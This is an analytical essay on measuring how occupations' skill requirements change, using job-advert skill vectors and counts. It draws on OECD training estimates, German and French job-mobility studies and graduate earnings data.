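If D = 0.7 and 40% of the skills are again replaced, an occupation with 5 skills scores 0.127, almost six times the 0.022 for one with 40 skills. But if the skills are completely unrelated (D = 1), both score 0.4. The measure is therefore biased towards short lists only when an occupation's skills have something in common, which they usually do.

The batchmaker's actual score is 4.8 times the programmer's. For averaging alone to produce this, the programmer's core list would have to be at least 4.8 times as long as the batchmaker's. That is possible, because core lists vary widely in length. The published paper has a chart of occupations with up to 80 core skills, and it includes only 484 of the 721 occupations, which implies that the other 237 have more than 80.

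### What happens without averaging

The largest-distance measure described earlier avoids averages. In their preprint, Tong and colleagues used it along with two versions that take the distance ranked 5% or 10% from the top. Lower-skilled occupations scored higher on all three, whether "lower-skilled" meant fewer core skills, lower pay or less education, but the strength of the link varied greatly. The table shows how much of the variation in scores between occupations each characteristic accounts for on its own.

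| Measure of change | Number of core skills | Pay | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between average vectors | 44% | 2% | 3% |
| Largest distance to an old skill | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Distance ranked 5% from the top | 49% | 8% | 7% |
| Distance ranked 10% from the top | 54% | 11% | 9% |

Averaging can't be the only cause of the new ranking, because the pattern remains without it. But when occupations are compared by their largest distance, the link with the number of core skills almost disappears. An occupation with half as many core skills as another has a largest distance only about 0.007 greater.

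The largest distance is a demanding test of this finding because an occupation that adds 50 skills has more chances to add a very unfamiliar one than an occupation that adds five. Occupations with short lists still score slightly higher, which is evidence that their new skills really are more distant.

The largest distance is also very sensitive to tagging errors. In a supplement to their article, Labussière and Bol list the 20 skills that appeared most often in British adverts for nursery nurses. One of them is Atlassian Bamboo, a tool for building and testing software, which was tagged in 2.3% of the adverts. Lightcast's software probably matched the word "bamboo" used in another sense, such as the name of a nursery. An error like this adds only 0.023 to a sum of share changes, but the distance to the mistagged skill could easily be the largest in a nursery nurse's list.

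Using the distance ranked 5% from the top removes such oddities from long lists of new skills but not from short ones. It leaves out the four most distant skills for an occupation with 100 new skills, but none for an occupation with only four. This difference could explain some of the jump from 2.5% to 49%.

A new skill is also less likely to be close to an old one when the list of old skills is short. Suppose each old skill has a 5% chance of being closely related to a given new skill. The chance that at least one is closely related is 23% with 5 old skills and 87% with 40. Short lists would therefore tend to produce larger distances even if employers chose new skills at random.

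This is a real effect if the lists show what workers know, since someone with 40 skills has more to build on than someone with five. It is misleading if batchmakers know many things job adverts leave out. The link with pay is less exposed to this problem than the link with the number of core skills, because pay isn't calculated from the skill list. But better-paid occupations tend to list more skills, so list length could still explain part of the pay result.

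### Does the 5% cut-off matter?

When Tong and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a weighted average of all skills, occupations with fewer core skills still changed more, but the link was weaker. A regression that also controlled for whether a few employers dominated hiring explained 22% of the variation with the weighted average, down from 35% with the cut-off. The two regressions cover slightly different samples, so the weighting may not explain the whole drop.

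This check shows that skills crossing an arbitrary threshold are not the whole explanation, but it doesn't remove the effect of averaging. When the skills have unequal weights, the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/m. That sum is 0.1 if adverts divide their mentions equally between ten skills, and 0.01 if they divide them equally between 100. So if an occupation's adverts keep mentioning the same few skills, averaging affects it as if its skill list were short, however many rare skills are also on the list.

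Versions that used only the top 50% or top 75% of skills gave almost identical results. This agreement adds little support, because the skills left out are the rarest and would have had almost no weight.

### Occupations with few adverts

Chance exaggerates change in occupations with few adverts, partly by moving skills in and out of the core list when employers' demands haven't changed.

Because such random replacements point in unrelated directions, averaging gives an occupation with few core skills a higher score than one with many, even when both have the same amount of random turnover.

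The number of adverts also affects the length of the core skills list. Core skills are 5% of all the different skills in an occupation's adverts, and a larger sample picks up more rare skills, so an occupation tends to gain core skills just by having more adverts. If 100 adverts mention 200 different skills, the occupation has 10 core skills. If 10,000 adverts for the same work mention 2,000, it has 100. An occupation can therefore have a short list partly because it has few adverts, and random error could contribute to the strong correlation between short lists and high scores.

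But noise probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. The 167 million adverts average about 26,000 per occupation per year, and samples that large have little random error. When Tong and colleagues gave more weight to occupations with more adverts, the number of core skills still accounted for 30% of the variation in skill change.

A check on employer concentration supports the same conclusion. Tong and colleagues wanted to know whether a few employers' decisions explained the result, because one company's new computer system can change an occupation's whole skill list if no other company is hiring. They measured concentration by squaring each employer's share of an occupation's adverts in a local market and adding the squares. Concentration is 0.1 when ten employers post one advert each, and 1 when a single employer posts all the adverts.

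The measure also partly reflects a shortage of adverts, since a market with only one advert must have a concentration of 1. Accounting for this shortage reduced the estimated effect of the number of core skills by about an eighth, from 0.048 to 0.042. The fall would probably have been larger if scarce adverts were the main cause.

Concentration, meaning how few employers were advertising, mattered more for the result on pay. Pay alone accounted for 3% of the variation in skill change in this sample, and pay and concentration together accounted for 19%. Concentration was therefore a much better guide to an occupation's skill change than pay.

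Errors in occupation codes can also have a large effect on small occupations. According to Labussière and Bol, a test of American data from 2013 found that 73% of Lightcast's six-digit codes were correct, though the software has probably improved since. If one occupation has 100,000 adverts and another has 1,000, miscoding 1% of the larger occupation's adverts as the smaller one means that half of the adverts under the smaller occupation's code are for the wrong job. Any later change in the coding could then look like a large change in the work.

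Random error could also explain the correlation of 0.95 that Tong and colleagues found between average yearly skill change and unemployment. They attribute it to employers asking for less as applicants become scarcer, but the score doesn't distinguish added requirements from dropped ones. If employers add requirements in a slump and drop them in the recovery, the average vector moves both times, so scores need not be low in a recovery.

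### Short adverts for low-wage jobs

A short skill list may reflect the advert more than the job. The British adverts that Labussière and Bol studied had five skills on average, and three-quarters had seven or fewer. Adverts for elementary occupations, such as cleaning and basic warehouse work, had a median of only two. Lightcast found no skills in 8.6% of adverts, typically those for jobs that didn't require specific qualifications.

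If job adverts leave out most of what a job involves, a small change in how employers write them can look like a large change in the work. Suppose adverts for a packing job have always mentioned lifting and cleaning, and employers start adding "basic computer skills" because applicants now search online and read longer adverts. A third of the listed skills are then new, even if packers were already using the warehouse computer.

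Short adverts also provide less information about which skills belong together. An advert with six skills contains 15 pairs of skills, while an advert with two contains only one. Word2vec learns from these pairs, so it has less data for placing skills that appear mainly in low-wage adverts. Their positions may be less accurate, and some related manual skills may look further apart than they are. Labussière and Bol had the same problem and chose a method designed for short texts, which pools the pairs from all adverts.

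Labussière and Bol also checked whether employers omit skills that the job title already implies. They looked at eight professions that British law regulates and found that adverts for all eight included specific skills. Every advert for a dentist mentioned dentistry, for example. This suggests that adverts for highly trained workers describe their jobs reasonably well, but the check did not cover unregulated jobs such as packing or food production.

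Coverage was uneven even within the eight. Only 42% of adverts for dental nurses mentioned dentistry, and more than a quarter of those for nursery nurses did not mention childcare. If employers had become more likely to mention such obvious skills, childcare could have risen sharply in the adverts without any nursery nurse having to learn it.

### Different jobs with the same occupation code

An average also hides differences between the jobs it combines. Labussière and Bol give the example of two adverts for a Legionella risk assessor, someone who checks water systems for dangerous bacteria. Each advert lists six skills. One list includes water sampling and knowledge of cooling towers, while the other includes Microsoft Word, Excel and site surveys. The first job seems to involve mainly practical work on site, and the second more time in an office.

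To compare such jobs, they sorted the skills in 600,000 adverts into 19 overlapping categories, based on which skills employers requested together. Each advert's profile showed how strongly it drew on each category. The practical assessor's profile was 89% facility maintenance. The other assessor's was 39% facility maintenance, 25% office administration and 19% project management, with the rest spread over other categories.

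Labussière and Bol compared the whole spread of profiles in one occupation with the whole spread in another, rather than reducing each occupation to an average. Most occupations differed about as much from others in the same broad group as from those in different groups, so they concluded that occupations are not coherent bundles of skills.

That conclusion applies more clearly to broad groups than to detailed occupations, because their method measures how well occupations can be told apart, not how varied each one is. Their wage results are better evidence of variety within detailed occupations. The most detailed British occupation codes accounted for 40% of the variation in advertised wages, and adding the skill profiles raised this to 46%. Skill differences between jobs with the same code therefore matter to employers.

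This variety can make Tong and colleagues' score too high when the mix of jobs shifts. It can also make the score too low. If some employers add office skills while others drop them, the average may hardly change even though some workers need retraining.

Neither error obviously favours lower-skilled occupations. Tong and colleagues also adjusted for differences in skills within each occupation, and for changes in those differences, and report that lower-skilled occupations still changed more. The mix of jobs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole ranking, although the adjustment accounts only for the differences it measures.

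### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would use the share of each occupation's core skills that were new in 2018, which adjusts for the length of the skill list but ignores distance. A researcher could compare this share with list length, pay and education. If it ranked occupations in nearly the same order as the vector score, distance would have added little. If technical occupations returned to the top, distance would explain most of the change in ranking.

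Another option is to give every occupation a list of the same length, such as its 20 most requested skills. This would remove the direct effect of list length on the average and compare each new skill with the same number of old ones. The adverts would still differ in how informative they are, because the twentieth skill might appear in 30% of adverts for programmers but only 1% of those for batchmakers.

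Shuffling the skill vectors would test whether the positions of the skills matter. The researcher would keep every occupation's skill list but reassign the 15,182 vectors at random, so that Python might get the vector for phlebotomy. They would then recalculate all the scores and repeat the process many times. Any link between the shuffled scores and list length could come only from the way the measure is built. If the link were much stronger with the real vectors, the distances between skills would have to explain the difference.

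A complete shuffle, however, makes the skills within each occupation almost unrelated. Averaging favours short lists much less in that case, so the test could make the built-in bias look smaller than it is. A better version would keep the old skills and replace each new skill with a random one. The replacements' distances from the old list would come from the same pool for every occupation. Lists would keep their length, their turnover and most of their internal similarity, but no occupation would systematically gain more distant skills than another.

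To measure noise, a researcher could split an occupation's 2010 adverts randomly into two halves and calculate the score between them. Both halves come from the same year, so any score above zero is due to chance. Each half has more random error than the full set of adverts, so the noise between two full years of that size would be roughly half the split-sample score. If an occupation scored 0.08 between 2010 and 2018 and 0.10 between two halves of 2010, chance would account for about 0.05 of the 0.08, or more than half of the apparent change.

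Splitting the adverts would not detect errors that affect both halves equally, such as a consistently wrong tag or employers' habit of leaving out obvious skills. Finding those errors would require reading a sample of the original adverts from both years.

Researchers could run most of these tests without buying the adverts. Tong and colleagues have published the skill vectors and the yearly skill requirements for each occupation, which are enough for the normalised count, the equal lists and the shuffling. Only the split samples and reading the adverts require the original data, which Lightcast licenses.

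## How much training does a given skill distance stand for?

Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to convert skill distance into training time. The most direct attempt implies that the typical occupation changed by about 18 days' worth of schooling between 2010 and 2018, but it relies on the education that employers ask for, which skill distance hardly predicts. The OECD has better data on what adults can do, but its estimates are for people who change occupations, not for those who stay in an occupation as it changes.

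### Pairing adverts

In their preprint, Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of job adverts in the same occupation where one listed all the other's skills plus others. If the advert with more skills also required more education, the difference in education might show how much schooling the extra skills take.

One such pair of adverts is for administrative assistants. Both jobs require communication, administrative support, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The more senior job also requires direct mail, newsletters, portal tools, the customer-management program Siebel and the mainframe software CICS. The distance between the adverts' average skill vectors is 0.17. The junior job requires 14 years of education (an associate's degree) and the senior one 16 (a bachelor's).

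The extra two years are probably not for learning those five skills. Few bachelor's degrees teach Siebel or newsletters, and an employer might want a graduate simply because the job is more senior.

To find pairs like this, Tong and colleagues started with a random 10% of the adverts from 2010. Within each occupation, they took the pairs in which the longer advert required more education and found the most common number of extra skills. They reasoned that people usually gain that many skills by taking a higher degree. They then went back to the full sample and kept every pair whose number of extra skills was within one of that figure, even if both adverts required the same education. They analysed these pairs individually and also averaged them by occupation and number of extra skills.

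| What they compared | Extra schooling per unit of distance | Standard error | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,257 occupation averages | 1.84 years | 0.35 | 2.1% |
| 6,585,524 single pairs | 0.74 years | 0.007 | 0.2% |

Every occupation moved far less than a whole unit of distance. The link was also positive and statistically significant in six other random samples.

The two rates differ by a factor of 2.5. A single advert lists only a few skills, so the distance between two adverts contains a lot of random error, which makes the link look flatter than it is. Averaging removes much of this error. But comparing averages also means comparing nurses with office staff, whose employers may differ in how readily they ask for degrees. This could make the link look steeper than it is within any one occupation.

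### A clear link that predicts little

Chance alone would almost never produce either link in samples this large. The standard error measures how precisely the data estimate the average rate, and it shrinks with more observations. R-squared, the share of variation accounted for, measures how closely individual cases follow that rate, and more data do not raise it.

Skill distance barely helps predict the education difference for each of the 1,257 averages. Always guessing the overall mean gives a typical error of about 1.18 years, and using distance reduces it to 1.17 years. If you picked two of the averages at random, the one with the larger skill distance would have the larger education difference only about 55% of the time, assuming roughly normal distributions.

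The standard errors are probably too small as well. An advert that lists three common skills can be the shorter advert in thousands of pairs, so 6.6 million pairs contain much less information than 6.6 million independent observations would.

The test also can't show that distance predicts schooling better than a count of new skills. Tong and colleagues kept the number of extra skills nearly constant within each occupation, but it still varies between occupations. Adverts with more extra skills will tend to be further from the shorter advert, and may also require more education. The regressions don't include the number of extra skills, so a count might have predicted schooling just as well.

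### From scores to days

Multiplying an occupation's score by the rate, and then by 365, gives its change in days of schooling.

| Occupation | Score | Days at 1.84 years per unit | Days at 0.74 years per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmer | 0.017 | 11 | 5 |
| Median occupation | 0.027 | 18 | 7 |
| Food batchmaker | 0.082 | 55 | 22 |
| Most changed occupation | 0.340 | 228 (about seven and a half months) | 92 (about three months) |

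The preprint gives 11 calendar days of training for the programmer and 51 for the batchmaker, although its own score and rate imply 55 for the batchmaker. If a year of schooling has about 180 days of classes, the median occupation's 18 calendar days equal nine days of classes. The standard error alone puts the 18 days between 11 and 25. Using single pairs instead of averages lowers the estimate from 18 days to seven, so the choice of method matters more than sampling error.

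The 18-day increase is an average across adverts, and no worker would take an 18-day course because of it. Education in the adverts has only five values (12, 14, 16, 18 and 21 years), so the smallest possible increase for any one advert is two years. The average would rise by 18 days if 2.5% of adverts moved up by one two-year step and the rest stayed the same.

Taken literally, the total is small. Over eight years, 18 days is a little over two days a year, and even the batchmaker's 55 days is only about a week a year. But the conversion leaves out any training that a new skill requires regardless of how similar it is to an old one. In the regression, that training would be included in the constant (the education difference expected at zero distance), which the preprint does not report.

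The conversion also treats a distance between two short adverts as equivalent to the same distance between two long lists of core skills. Suppose one advert lists five skills and another lists the same five plus five more, with every skill at a distance of 0.9 from every other. The distance between the two adverts is 0.18, which converts to 118 days. If an occupation with 40 core skills adds the same five, its average moves by only 0.01, or seven days. The new skills are just as unfamiliar in both cases, but they change the average of a long list less. The programmer's 11 days are especially doubtful because programmers probably have a long list.

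Another mismatch is that the longer advert in each pair only adds skills, while an occupation's score also rises when employers drop skills. The conversion can therefore count days of schooling for skills that workers no longer need.

Converting distances into days doesn't confirm the ranking of occupations either. The conversion multiplies every score by the same rate, which leaves the order unchanged, so the batchmaker is ahead of the programmer in days only because it is ahead in distance. The conversion also can't show that counts overstate total retraining, because Deming and Noray never converted their scores into time.

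The published paper is more cautious than the preprint. Its main text omits the days and the rate and cites a supplementary note for the estimates of education costs. Tong and colleagues also changed the claim that the new skills in lower-skilled jobs "require more time, expense, and effort in retraining" to "likely require", and they list the lack of data on workers' actual learning costs as a limitation.

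### What degree requirements leave out

The preprint's method would record no extra schooling for a batchmaker who took a two-week database course, because the next advert for the job would still list a high-school diploma as the requirement. It would also record none if a job required a different degree at the same level. Tong and colleagues give the example of a data analyst who moves from a media company to a biotech company. Both employers may want a bachelor's degree, but in different subjects.

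Only half of the adverts in the data state an education requirement, and the method can use only pairs of adverts that both state one. The resulting rate therefore depends most on occupations where employers often specify degrees and the required level varies. It may be a poor guide for occupations in which almost every employer asks for a high-school diploma or nothing.

Some employers provide the training themselves. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, found that the share of American job adverts mentioning training programmes rose from 3.4% in January 2018 to 8.1% in August 2025. Such offers are most common in jobs that require less education and experience, such as security and home health care, and rare in software development. Measuring training by degree requirements therefore leaves out employers' own courses, mainly in jobs that require less education.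 It also leaves out the time programmers spend learning new languages, which they often teach themselves.

A degree requirement can also overstate training time. Employers may require a degree to reduce the number of applications or as a sign of general ability, and they had plenty of applicants in 2010, when unemployment was high. Some of the extra education required in the longer adverts may be unrelated to the extra skills.

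### The OECD's estimates

Bechichi, Grundke and colleagues (2018), in *Moving Between Jobs*, estimated training needs for the OECD without using adverts. Their data come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy and numeracy, on a scale from 0 to 500, and asks them what they do at work. They combined 31 countries and calculated average scores for 127 groups of occupations. A worker who moves from occupation A to occupation B has a shortage in any skill where B's average is higher:

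shortage = sum over those skills of weight × (B's average score − A's average score)

Skills in which A's average is higher add nothing to the shortage, so the shortage depends on the direction of the move, whereas cosine distance is the same both ways.

To convert shortages into years, they looked at how average schooling varied with average literacy and numeracy across the 127 groups. This gave the weights:

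years of education = 0.056 × literacy shortage + 0.027 × numeracy shortage

A 20-point shortage in literacy therefore corresponds to 1.12 years of education, and the same shortage in numeracy to 0.54 years. A secretary needs about 0.8 years of additional education to become a numerical clerk, a job that includes bookkeeping, but the reverse move requires none.

Literacy and numeracy account for 83% of the variation in schooling between these groups, compared with about 2% for skill distance in the preprint. But the OECD had an easier task because it looked at whole occupations, from cleaners to doctors, which differ greatly in both schooling and test scores, while Tong and colleagues looked at differences between adverts within the same occupation. The link also doesn't prove that 1.12 more years of education would raise an adult's literacy by 20 points, because people who read well tend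 to stay in education longer. And the averages describe the people who hold the jobs, who may read better than the work requires.

Bechichi and colleagues also tried adding training in the current job to years of schooling. The weights hardly changed, at 0.062 for literacy and 0.026 for numeracy. This is only weak evidence that such training doesn't matter, since even several weeks of it would add little to 12 or more years of school.

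On average, a move from one managerial occupation to another requires about half a year of education. A move between elementary occupations, such as cleaning, requires almost a year. These figures don't contradict the preprint's much smaller figure of 18 days, because changing occupations usually requires more learning than keeping up with changes in the same occupation.

*Occupational mobility, skills and training needs*, a follow-up by Bechichi, Jamet and colleagues, grouped moves by whether they required up to six months, up to a year, or up to three years of training. According to the OECD's summary of the study, workers in almost every occupation could make at least one acceptable move, one that wastes few of their skills and costs them little income, with no more than a year of training. Workers in low-skilled occupations had fewer such moves to choose from. A related OECD analysis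 estimated that in most occupations at high risk of automation, the average worker could move to a safer occupation with about a year of training. Its lower estimates of the cost of helping all these workers move range from less than 0.5% to more than 2% of a year's GDP, depending on the country.

### Why the OECD's two distances disagree

The estimates in years of education cover only literacy and numeracy. Bechichi and colleagues calculated a separate distance for five skills that they inferred from how often people do certain tasks at work. These skills are computing, managing and communicating, accounting and selling, advanced numeracy, and organising one's own work.

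The two kinds of distance follow opposite patterns. Moves within the elementary group involve larger shortages of literacy and numeracy than moves within the professional or managerial groups. Shortages of task skills are largest in moves between different kinds of professionals or technicians, and smaller in moves between elementary occupations or between machine operators.

Bechichi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the work itself. Technicians who repair computers and technicians who repair cars do very different things, even if they read and calculate equally well. The choice of questions probably contributes too, because the task measures draw on activities such as emailing, budgeting and negotiating, and none measures skill with tools or materials. Two manual jobs can therefore look alike because neither involves much office work, even if one worker mixes food and the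 other lays bricks.

A move can look easy by one measure and harder by the other. A numerical clerk who becomes a client information worker, for example in a call centre, has no shortage in literacy or numeracy but a shortage of 0.4 in task skills, where each skill is measured in standard deviations. For the opposite move, the shortages are 12.9 points in literacy and numeracy, or about half a year of education, and 1.8 in task skills.

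An earlier German study by Nedelkoska and colleagues converted task distances into years of schooling. Bechichi and colleagues took their method from that study but chose not to convert their task distances this way. They argue that schools teach literacy and numeracy, but people learn task skills mainly on the job, so years of schooling would be the wrong unit.

Their argument also applies to the preprint's rate of 1.84 years. Many skills in job adverts, such as Siebel and direct mail, are closer to task skills than to literacy, and workers are more likely to learn them on the job than through a degree. A better conversion would use records of how long workers took to become competent after their employer introduced a new tool or task, including time spent on short courses and learning from colleagues.

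## Do workers' job moves, wages and skill gaps follow distance or counts?

Workers' job moves, wages and skill gaps follow both distance and counts, but in different situations. Workers usually move to occupations similar to their old ones and lose less pay when they do, which supports measuring distance. When requirements change within an occupation, most of the evidence comes from counts. Graduates in fast-changing careers have slower earnings growth, and employees in fast-changing jobs are more likely to lack skills they need. None of these studies compares the two kinds of measure on the same workers.

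### Most moves are short

*How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008) used West German social security records from 1975 to 2001 to follow men from the start of their careers. A separate survey asked employees which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, teaching or planning. The paper described each of 64 occupations by the share of its workers who did each task, and measured the distance between two occupations as the cosine distance between their lists of shares.

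These distances are based on what workers say they do, so they avoid some of the gaps in job adverts. For example, 34% of bakers said they taught or trained others and 30% said they organised work or managed staff, tasks that an advert for a baker might not mention.

Gathmann and Schönberg then compared real moves with a benchmark in which people who leave an occupation choose a new one at random, with probability proportional to its size. Real moves were much shorter, and they became shorter as workers gained experience. Ten years of experience reduced the distance of a graduate's typical move by 0.16, which is large compared with the average distance of 0.24 between occupations. For workers with an apprenticeship, the reduction was only 0.03.

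Tong and colleagues ran a similar check on their skill vectors. For 1,956 pairs of occupations, they compared the similarity of the two occupations with the number of Americans who had moved between them in the past year. The correlation was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.33). The sizes of the two occupations accounted for 6% of the variation in moves, and adding similarity raised this to 14%.

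Similarity therefore helps predict where workers go, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Pay, location and licensing rules also affect moves, and a survey records few moves between most pairs of occupations. The 1,956 pairs are under 1% of the roughly 260,000 possible among 721 occupations. Tong and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of moves, which is undefined for zero, so they probably left out pairs with no recorded moves. If those pairs tend to be distant, the true link is stronger than 0.28.

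Using Irish data, Yadav, McHale and Galetti (2026) also found in *New Technologies, Digital Skills, and Occupational Mobility* that workers move less between occupations with a greater skill mismatch. The mismatch was a stronger barrier when both occupations relied heavily on digital skills. They also found that occupations that are easier to enter are harder to leave, which a symmetric distance can't explain.

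People may also choose similar work because they enjoy it, even if they could easily learn something else. Evidence on pay helps rule out enjoyment as the whole explanation.

### Distant moves cost more pay

If skills carry over between similar occupations, a worker's old wage should predict the new wage better after a move to a similar occupation than after a move to a distant one. Gathmann and Schönberg found this for all education groups, and most clearly for graduates. Workers whose old wage was 10% higher earned about 3.5% more in the new job after moves between the most similar occupations, but almost no more after moves between the most distant ones. A preference for familiar tasks would not produce this pattern, because workers would, if anything, accept lower pay to keep doing work they liked.

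Time spent in the old occupation also paid off more after a short move. For graduates, each year was worth 2.3% on the new wage after the most similar move. After a move of median distance, it was worth about 1.6%. (The draft gives 1.0%, but its own coefficients imply 1.6%.)

Gathmann and Schönberg then estimated how much pay a graduate loses when forced out of an occupation after ten years. They used workers whose workplaces had closed, because people who choose to leave may be going to a better job. The estimated loss was 12.3% if the graduate moved to a similar occupation (a shorter move than 90% of moves) and 30.1% if the graduate moved to a very different one (a longer move than 90% of moves).

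The estimated pay loss from changing occupations has two parts. Each year in an occupation adds about 1% to a graduate's pay, which the graduate loses in a move to any other occupation. Each year also adds another 2.3%, which carries over to the extent that the new tasks resemble the old ones.

| New occupation | Lost at any distance | Lost because tasks differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 10.0% | 2.3% | 12.3% |
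| Very different | 10.0% | 20.1% | 30.1% |

This resembles the earlier formula for the cost of learning a skill, which had a fixed cost plus one that rose with distance. If the loss were proportional to distance, it would be almost nine times as large for the distant move as for the similar one, but the estimated loss is only about two and a half times as large. The figures come from a regression, and the workers still chose their new occupations, so the figures don't show what would happen to people assigned to a new occupation at random.

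The published version, *How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010), attributes up to 52% of wage growth to skills that carry over between similar occupations. The draft's estimate was 40% or more for graduates. Gathmann and Schönberg also cite Poletaev and Robinson (2008), who used American data on what occupations involve and likewise found that workers keep part of their specific skills when they change occupation.

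In Gathmann and Schönberg's model, workers lose pay because the new job doesn't use some of their old skills. Retraining pressure depends on which new skills they lack, so these pay losses don't measure it. A surgeon who becomes a cleaner loses a lot of pay but has little to learn. A food batchmaker who stays in the same job but has to take on database administration may have a lot to learn without losing any pay, because the job still uses the old skills. Cosine distance treats unused skills and missing skills alike, so it can be a good guide to pay losses even when it is a poor guide to how much a worker has to learn.

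### When occupations become more alike

Comparing occupations at one point in time can't rule out that moves between similar occupations are easier for some other reason, such as a shared employer or professional network. A better test is whether moves become more common when two occupations become more alike. Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026) ran this test for the spread of digital technology in the 2010s in *Labor-Market Adjustment to Technological Change*.

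They measured skill requirements with American job adverts from 2011 to 2019, and job moves with French payroll records that cover almost all employees. Using adverts from another country makes it unlikely that the moves caused the changes in skill requirements, but it assumes that French occupations changed in much the same way as American ones.

For each occupation, they calculated the angle between its skill shares and those of information technology (IT) jobs in 2011. The digital distance between two occupations is the difference between their angles:

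digital distance between A and B = |A's angle from IT jobs − B's angle from IT jobs|

The digital distance between nursing and bricklaying would be zero if both were equally far from IT work, however different the two jobs are otherwise. Dupuy and colleagues therefore adjusted for how similar the occupations' other skills were.

Between 2011 and 2019, 60% of occupations moved closer to IT work when measured with job adverts, and 70% when measured with O\*NET. The digital distance fell for 65% of pairs and rose for the rest. The database language SQL and Microsoft Office were two of the skills that contributed most, so ordinary office software was involved in much of the change.

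To estimate the effect on moves, they used a gravity model, which economists first developed to explain trade between countries. Cortes and Gallipoli (2018) had used one to study moves between occupations, but with distances that stayed the same over time. In simplified form, the new version is:

expected moves from A to B = exp(a × distance in 2011 + b × change in distance + effect of A + effect of B + other controls)

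The effects of A and B account for anything that makes an occupation easy to leave or attractive to join in general, such as its size or pay. The estimate of b therefore depends on whether pairs that became closer exchanged more workers than other pairs involving the same occupations. Pairs whose digital distance fell by one standard deviation more than average had about 10% to 12% more moves.

Moves between two occupations increased when both added digital skills, but not detectably when both dropped older, non-digital ones. This is a reason to doubt measures of retraining pressure that count a dropped skill as much as a new one, as Deming and Noray's measure does.

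Dupuy and colleagues also simulated how much the changes in distance had increased job moves across the whole labour market. They estimated an increase of 3.3%, compared with 15% from the growth and decline of occupations. The effect of distance was about half as large as the effect of growth and decline for high-skilled workers, and about a tenth as large for low-skilled workers.

These simulations are less certain than the estimates for pairs. In an earlier version of the study, *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, dated February 2026, the effect on lower-skilled workers went in the opposite direction:

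| Result | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations that moved closer to IT work | 80% | 60% |
| Pairs that became closer in digital skills | About 50% | 65% |
| Difference in moves per standard deviation of change | About 9% | 10% to 12% |
| Effect on moves out of lower-skilled jobs | 1.6% to 1.7% fewer | About 2% more |

The definition of distance changed between the two versions. In February, the researchers used the straight-line distance between skill lists, left out very common skills and compared each occupation with the IT jobs of the same year. In August, they used the angle between the lists and kept the IT jobs of 2011 as a fixed reference, because IT jobs were changing. The link between distance and job moves remained after these changes, but the conclusion about which workers benefited did not.

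The February version also found that an extra unit of distance has less effect when two occupations are already far apart. This fits the earlier suggestion that learning effort levels off at large distances.

High retraining pressure within two occupations can also make them more similar. If batchmakers and warehouse clerks both start using stock-control software, moving between the jobs becomes easier, but only after both groups have learned the software.

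### Distance between jobs is not distance between skills

The German and French studies measure how far apart two occupations are, but they treat all skills as equally different from one another. Gathmann and Schönberg give each of their 19 tasks its own axis, at right angles to the rest, and Dupuy and colleagues do the same with about 13,000 skills. So if one job requires Python and another JavaScript, those two skills add nothing to the measured similarity between the jobs.

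These studies show that workers benefit when their old and new jobs have skills in common. A count can also capture this overlap if it records the share of the new job's skills that the old job also required. The studies don't show that an unfamiliar skill takes less retraining when it resembles a familiar one, which is the assumption on which Tong and colleagues differ from Deming and Noray.

Gathmann and Schönberg acknowledge that equipping machines may be more like repairing than like teaching. They got similar results when they combined the 19 tasks into three groups (analytical, manual and interactive), which takes some account of similarity between tasks. Dupuy and colleagues also got similar results when they combined their skills into 620 groups.

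The check by Tong and colleagues does use graded distances between skills, but the skill vectors explained only "moderately more" of the variation in job moves than factor analysis did. A more direct test would predict moves from the proportion of skills two occupations share, then add the skill vectors and see whether the prediction improves.

### Earnings in fast-changing careers

Deming and Noray provide the main evidence that the amount of change matters, even when many new skills are close to old ones. They used their skill-change scores for college subjects to compare graduates' earnings at different ages in American survey data from 2009 to 2017.

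Graduates in fast-changing subjects start with a large pay advantage that shrinks with age. Graduates of a subject with a score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between computer science and history, earn 30% more at age 24 and 20% more at age 50. When education graduates are excluded, the advantage falls from 52% to 16% between those ages. Most education graduates become teachers, whose job requirements change slowly and whose pay often follows a fixed scale.

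| Subject | Earnings advantage early in career | At age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | About 45% | 33% |
| Business | About 38% | 20% |

The earnings advantage of science and social science graduates grows with age. Computer science and engineering graduates' earnings grow more slowly in relative terms, but they do not fall, and at 50 these graduates still earn more than most others.

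Deming and Noray explain this as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker's earnings in year t of a career are:

earnings = wage rate × [starting skill + (t − 1) × yearly learning] × (1 − share of tasks replaced each year)^(t − 1)

Suppose starting skill is 1 and yearly learning is 0.05. After ten years, earnings are 36% higher if 1% of the career's tasks are replaced each year, but 11% higher if 3% are. Small differences in the yearly rate of task replacement can add up to a large difference in earnings over a career.

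The model assumes that workers learn every new task from scratch, but the earnings data can't confirm this. If workers already knew half of what each new task required, replacing 3% of tasks a year would have the same effect as replacing 1.5% with completely unfamiliar ones. Earnings in the example would rise by 29% either way. Flat earnings could therefore come from many partly familiar new tasks or from fewer unfamiliar ones.

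Other results suggest that the earnings advantage shrinks because of the jobs rather than the people who study these subjects. Among people working in STEM jobs with degrees in other subjects, the advantage fell from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade. Among computer science and engineering graduates working outside STEM, the advantage grew with age.

Many graduates also leave fast-changing jobs. The share of computer science and engineering graduates who work in computing or engineering falls from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50, while the share in management jobs outside STEM rises by almost as much. People who score high on an aptitude test leave sooner. At age 23, someone who scored one standard deviation above average was 4.9 percentage points more likely to work in STEM, but by 34 the difference was only 1.6 points. Deming and Noray argue that fast learners gain most in jobs where their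 knowledge stays useful. Promotion could also explain both patterns, since companies often promote their best engineers to management.

The link between skill change and young workers' pay also appears in earlier decades. In the late 1970s, STEM workers aged 23 to 26 had almost no extra pay advantage over older ones. The advantage rose to 18% and then 24% in the 1980s, when skill requirements changed quickly, and fell to 8% by the late 1990s as change slowed. But a boom in demand for technical workers could raise young workers' pay and change job requirements at the same time.

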